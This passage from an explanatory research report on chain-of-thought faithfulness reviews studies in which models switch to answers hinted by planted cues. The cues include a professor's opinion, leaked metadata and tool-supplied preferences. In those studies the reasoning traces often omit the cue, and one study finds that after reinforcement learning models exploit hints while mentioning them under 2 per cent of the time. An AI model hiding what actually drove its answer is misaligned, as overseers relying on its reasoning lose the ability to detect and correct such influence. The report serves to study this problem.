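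Extra tokens can also help a model regardless of their content, as the row of counting numbers helped Opus 4.5. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* cites an experiment in which models trained on random or corrupted working did about as well as models trained on correct working. In another example from the paper, a model miscalculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, to calculate the perimeter. Following the written steps literally would give the wrong perimeter, so the model's correct answer must have come from computation that the text doesn't describe.

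If the explanation ends by naming the train station, the model may simply repeat that line, as Garcia's models often did. The kiosks would then affect the answer only if they had led the model to write that line.

Finally, the professor's opinion may have led the model both to choose the station and to write reasons in its favour. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes a similar case that Lindsey and colleagues traced inside a model. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine came out as 0.8, which led to 4. Internally, it had worked backwards from the hint, producing 0.8 because that value would give 4. Changing 0.8 in the text might well have changed the answer, so an editing experiment could show that the text influenced the answer without revealing that the hint determined both.

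Researchers can test for a prior choice with probes, for extra computation with filler text, and for copying by removing the answer line. An unmentioned cause is harder to find because it could be anything in the prompt or the model's training, so researchers usually introduce one deliberately.

### Confidence curves in eight models

Lewis-Lim and colleagues combined planted cues with confidence curves to see whether a trace influenced the answer and whether the model acknowledged the cue in it. They tested three instruction-tuned models, two reasoning models (Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B) and three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from the four benchmarks in the flaw study above (CSQA, GPQA, LSAT and MuSR) and from StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions. After each reasoning step, the researchers forced an answer and recorded the probability of the option the model eventually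 chose.

The table shows how often the final answer differed from the direct one across all five datasets, with accuracy on CSQA for comparison.

| Models | Answer changed | CSQA accuracy, direct | CSQA accuracy, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 25% | 74–87% | 74–86% |
| Reasoning | 24% | 84–85% | 84–87% |
| Distilled | 65% | 19–20% | 66–86% |

Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that distilled models rely heavily on their reasoning, but chance may explain part of the difference. CSQA has five options, and the distilled models' direct answers were no more accurate than guesses. A direct answer picked at random would differ from the final answer 80 per cent of the time, whatever the reasoning did. The low accuracy is more likely to be because the prompt for a direct answer didn't work properly on CSQA than because the models lacked the knowledge. The largest distilled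 model, at least, got 86 per cent of the LSAT's reading comprehension questions right without reasoning.

The average for reasoning models combines very different results from different tasks. On the LSAT's logic puzzles, Qwen3-32B got 32 per cent right when it answered directly and 89 per cent after reasoning, so at least 57 per cent of its answers changed. On CSQA, its accuracy went from 85 to 84 per cent. How much a model needs its reasoning therefore depends at least as much on the task as on the type of model.

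Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured the normalised entropy of the direct answer, where 0 is certainty:

| Dataset | Distilled | Instruction-tuned | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| GPQA | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| LSAT | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| MuSR | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| StrategyQA | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.72 |

They infer that distilled models mostly reason from uncertainty instead of correcting a firm first answer. That seems mostly right, but entropy doesn't measure how much a model knows. On CSQA, the distilled models' entropy of 0.59 corresponds to about 2.6 effective answers out of five, so they favoured some options, yet they were right no more often than chance. They may have preferred certain letters regardless of the question. On StrategyQA, which has two options, the distilled models' entropy was 0.46, equivalent to a 90–10 split, while the reasoning models'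 was 0.72, equivalent to an 80–20 split. The distilled models were more confident, but their direct answers were right only 47 or 48 per cent of the time, compared with 71 to 73 per cent for the reasoning models.

In the instruction-tuned models, confidence mostly stayed flat over the reasoning trace, except on hard questions such as those in GPQA. Qwen3-32B behaved similarly, while QwQ-32B showed larger shifts even when its answer ended up the same. In the distilled models, confidence rose, often sharply and on the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take this late jump as a sign that the model needed the entire trace, but the jump would look the same if the last step merely stated the answer.

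### Cues that traces mention and cues they leave out

Lewis-Lim and colleagues ran the cue tests on CSQA and GPQA. One cue was the professor's opinion, which favoured a random option. The other was a block of metadata with an answer field, as though part of an answer key had ended up in the prompt. They kept the cases where the model switched to the cued option, and GPT-4.1 judged whether the trace acknowledged relying on the cue. A trace that only noted the cue's presence didn't pass. The scores below are the share of traces that passed, adjusted for switches that would have happened by chance.

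| Models | Professor | Metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 0.01–0.11 | 0.00–0.01 |
| Reasoning | 0.40–0.42 | 0.33–0.72 |
| Distilled | 0.33–0.51 | 0.00–0.41 |

Reasoning that had more influence on the answer was not more likely to mention what had influenced it. The distilled models' reasoning had the most influence, but it acknowledged the professor only about as often as the reasoning models' did, and the metadata much less often.

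The confidence curves show more directly that influence and faithfulness are different. Lewis-Lim and colleagues expected flat curves for traces that left out the cue, since a cue that determined the answer should have made that answer likely from the start. In the reasoning models, confidence in the cued option was high and stable throughout these traces. But it was also flat when the trace acknowledged the cue, as in QwQ-32B's traces on GPQA. In two of the distilled models, confidence in the cued option instead rose during the trace, whether or not the trace acknowledged the cue.

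So a trace can move a model towards the cued answer without mentioning the cue, and one that acknowledges the cue can leave the model's confidence almost unchanged. The evidence for the second finding is stronger. The rising curves come from models whose direct answers on CSQA were at chance, so their confidence in the cued option might have started low even if the cue had already determined their eventual answer. The rise shows that these models needed some text before they could give that answer, but it is weaker evidence that the reasons in the text led them to it.

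An explanation can also be both uninfluential and unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* gives the example of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined a rough estimate of the sum with other arithmetic features. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. This explanation came after the answer, so it can't have influenced the answer. The multiplication case in the table is invented to complete the four combinations.

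| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Strong influence | A model that can't multiply 347 by 286 directly writes out the partial products, adds them and answers with the sum. | A distilled model's trace raises the probability of the professor's option and never mentions the professor. |
| Little or no influence | A reasoning model acknowledges relying on the professor, but already favoured that option before it wrote anything. | A model adds 36 and 59 partly by estimation, then describes carrying the one. |

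The entry for the reasoning model is faithful only about the professor. Other factors that the researchers did not mention and that do not appear in the trace may have influenced the model's answer.

### Planted cues from 2023 to 2026

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 saw worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models often chose that position on the next question, which lowered accuracy by as much as 36 per cent, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tried six kinds of hint on reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 per cent. After reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than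 2 per cent of the time.

More recent results vary widely by model and type of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 questions, using the same six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The average share was 53.9 per cent when a user suggested the answer and 35.5 per cent when the hint was an earlier answer attributed to the model itself.

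A simple keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the answers shown after them. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and suppress it. The gap alone does not show this, because final answers are usually much shorter than the reasoning and leave out most of it. The rates also depend heavily on the detection method. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and for hints from a user, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than chance.

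Models that work as agents can find a cue in an email or a file as well as in the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested this with 15 open models, the largest of which, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. In one scenario, a county board votes on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model has information about the user's political views. This information is either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it comes either in the user's message or from a tool. Here the researchers required the trace to state a decision to tailor the answer to the cue, not just mention the cue.

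All 15 models stated this decision less often when the cue came from a tool, and less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. The gap between the user's message and the tool ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, on a scale from 0 to 1. To see what this means for oversight, Gema and colleagues calculate the share of all answers that follow the cue without saying so:

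unstated adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those traces that state the decision)

If half of the answers follow the cue, unstated adoption is 0.10 when 80 per cent of their traces state the decision to follow it, and 0.35 when only 30 per cent do. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap in unstated adoption between cues from the tool and cues in the user's message by at most 0.07.

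Some cases of unstated adoption may be coincidences. Each issue had two sides, and the cue favoured each side equally often, so a model unaffected by the cue would match it about half the time. The actual match rate was between 0.43 and 0.58. Gema and colleagues kept only scenarios in which the model took no firm position without the cue, which makes coincidence less likely but doesn't rule it out. If tool outputs have less effect on the answer, more of the matches would be accidental, and in those cases there would be no decision to follow the cue that could appear in the trace.

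A model can change what it acknowledges without changing what it does. Nguyen and Cox (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, shifted the activations of three small models to make them mention cues more often. The models still used the cues about as often as before, but less often without acknowledging it. Leading commercial models are harder to test because many display only a summary of their reasoning, which may omit something in the full text.

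### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that cue tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. Any short text must leave out most of what happens inside a model, so a trace might report real reasons but omit a cue that also mattered. In their main experiments on three small models, the usual cue test labelled at least 80 per cent of the traces unfaithful. Yet in many settings, replacing the trace with dots changed the answer in more than 20 per cent of these cases, and in one setting it did so in 60 per cent, so at least some of the traces evidently affected the answer.

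They also measured how much of a cue's effect passes through the trace. For each question, they took one trace written without the cue and one written with it, then recombined them:

direct effect = p(cued answer | question with cue, original trace) − p(cued answer | plain question, original trace)

indirect effect = p(cued answer | plain question, trace written under the cue) − p(cued answer | plain question, original trace)

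Suppose the cued answer has a probability of 0.05 with the plain question and the original trace. Adding the cue to the question raises it to 0.25, and swapping in the other trace instead raises it to 0.45. The direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect 0.40. With the professor's opinion as the cue, the indirect effect was above zero for all three models and all three datasets, even though the traces didn't mention the professor. (It isn't always positive. When the cue was metadata, Qwen3-32B's traces lowered the probability of the cued answer.)

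Zaman and Srivastava conclude that such traces aren't purely post hoc. But an indirect effect is a kind of influence and doesn't show that a trace is faithful. Lewis-Lim and colleagues would call a trace influential and unfaithful if it passes on the professor's opinion without mentioning it. The experiment also didn't remove the traces' conclusions, so a trace may pass on the opinion only by naming the professor's option at the end.

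They also argue that a model will often mention the cue if it gets more attempts. In Gemma 3 4B, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned the professor was close to 0.9. In the two other small models it stayed below 0.5, and for metadata it hardly rose with the number of attempts. If each trace has an independent 13 per cent chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 traces is 1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89, but someone who reads a single trace would still find no mention 87 per cent of the time. More attempts can show that a model is able to report the cue, but they don't make any single trace more complete.

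How much an omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A trace that omits the professor may still be informative about whether kiosks played any role in the answer, but a reader who wants to know what would change the answer needs to know about the professor.

### Must the answer depend on the explanation?

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* requires the conclusion to depend causally on the reasoning. It treats a step as irrelevant if replacing it with its negation would not change the answer. One of its examples is an explanation of why the square root of 144 is 12. Deleting the line "144 = 12 × 12" leaves the answer at 12, which the paper counts as a failure of causal relevance.

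A model may have used a fact even if its answer stays the same after the line stating that fact is deleted from the context, because the model can still recall the fact. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore distinguish contextual faithfulness, which is tested by editing the text, from parametric faithfulness, which concerns the knowledge stored in the model's parameters.

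To test the latter, they had a model write an explanation, then split it into sentences. For each sentence, they trained a copy of the model to give the sentence's content words a lower probability, while keeping its behaviour on other text close to the original. They then asked the copy the same question with no explanation in its context. They counted the explanation as faithful if this training changed the answer for at least one sentence. They used only questions that the original model answered the same way with and without reasoning.

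Across four small models and four datasets, unlearning changed the answer for 22 to 71 per cent of explanations. Inserting a mistake into the text, one of Lanham and colleagues' tests, changed the answer for 16 to 65 per cent. Unlearning gave the higher figure in 12 of the 16 comparisons. Editing the text can therefore miss knowledge that the model relies on.

Tutek and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound, because a model may reach the answer another way or the unlearning may fail. But accidental changes can inflate the figures. Unlearning a sentence also changed up to about 5 per cent of answers to unrelated questions. An explanation had about five sentences, and it counted if unlearning any one of them changed the answer. If each sentence had a 4 per cent chance of changing the answer by accident, at least one would do so 18 per cent of the time. Most of the reported rates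 are well above that, so accidents can't explain the main result, but the figures aren't a strict lower bound.

The test also doesn't measure whether writing the explanation raised the model's confidence, because it never puts the explanation in the model's context. A rationalisation could pass the test. For example, if a model immediately picks the bookstore because bookstores sell printed works, and then writes this down, the explanation gives the real reason but did not influence the answer.

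Much of the dispute therefore comes from two meanings of "reasoning". An answer can depend on the written text, or on the internal computation that the text describes. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* defines faithfulness in terms of the computation, but many of the experiments it cites edit the text. If causal dependence means dependence on the computation, then an explanation that fails this condition misreports how the model reached its answer, and the requirement seems right. Dependence on the text is what this report calls influence, and a faithful explanation doesn't need it. (The paper is also unclear about soundness. It calls its four conditions jointly necessary, yet says that soundness isn't strictly required because a model can itself reason badly.)

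The measures also seem to capture different things. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained three small models to score better on one measure and checked their scores on the others. Training on one text-editing test improved the score on another in 45 of 72 cases on a science dataset and in 51 of 72 on a logic dataset. Nearly all the cases should have improved if the tests captured a single property, and about half if training had only random effects on the other tests.

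Training on the unlearning test improved the text-based scores in 47 of 55 cases, and Sun and colleagues recommend that test as the more reliable training target. Its advantage by this count is small, since training on the text-editing tests improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases. The study did not include cue tests, so it doesn't show whether either kind of training would make a model more likely to mention the professor.

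### What each observation supports

Showing that a model's stated reasons produced its commitment to an answer takes several kinds of evidence, because each common observation fits more than one account of how the model reached that answer.

| Observation | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The distribution narrows after the explanation | The model is more confident with this text in its context | Whether the reasons, a stated conclusion, extra computation or an unmentioned cause narrowed it |
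| Confidence stays flat throughout the trace | The model would give the same answer if stopped at any point | Whether the text accurately reports how the model got there, and whether a failed check would have changed the answer |
| The answer flips after an edit to the text | The text can influence the answer | Which part of the edit mattered, and whether something unmentioned shaped the original text |
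| A probe predicts the answer before the reasoning | The activations already contain information that predicts the answer | Whether the model uses that information, and whether later reasoning could override it |
| The trace doesn't mention a cue that changed the answer | The explanation is incomplete about that cue | Whether the reasons it does give also contributed |
| The trace acknowledges the cue | The explanation reports one real cause, if the cue did change the answer | Whether it omits other causes, and whether writing it had any effect |
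| The direct answer changes after unlearning a step | The model probably relies on the knowledge in that step | Whether writing the step made the model more confident |
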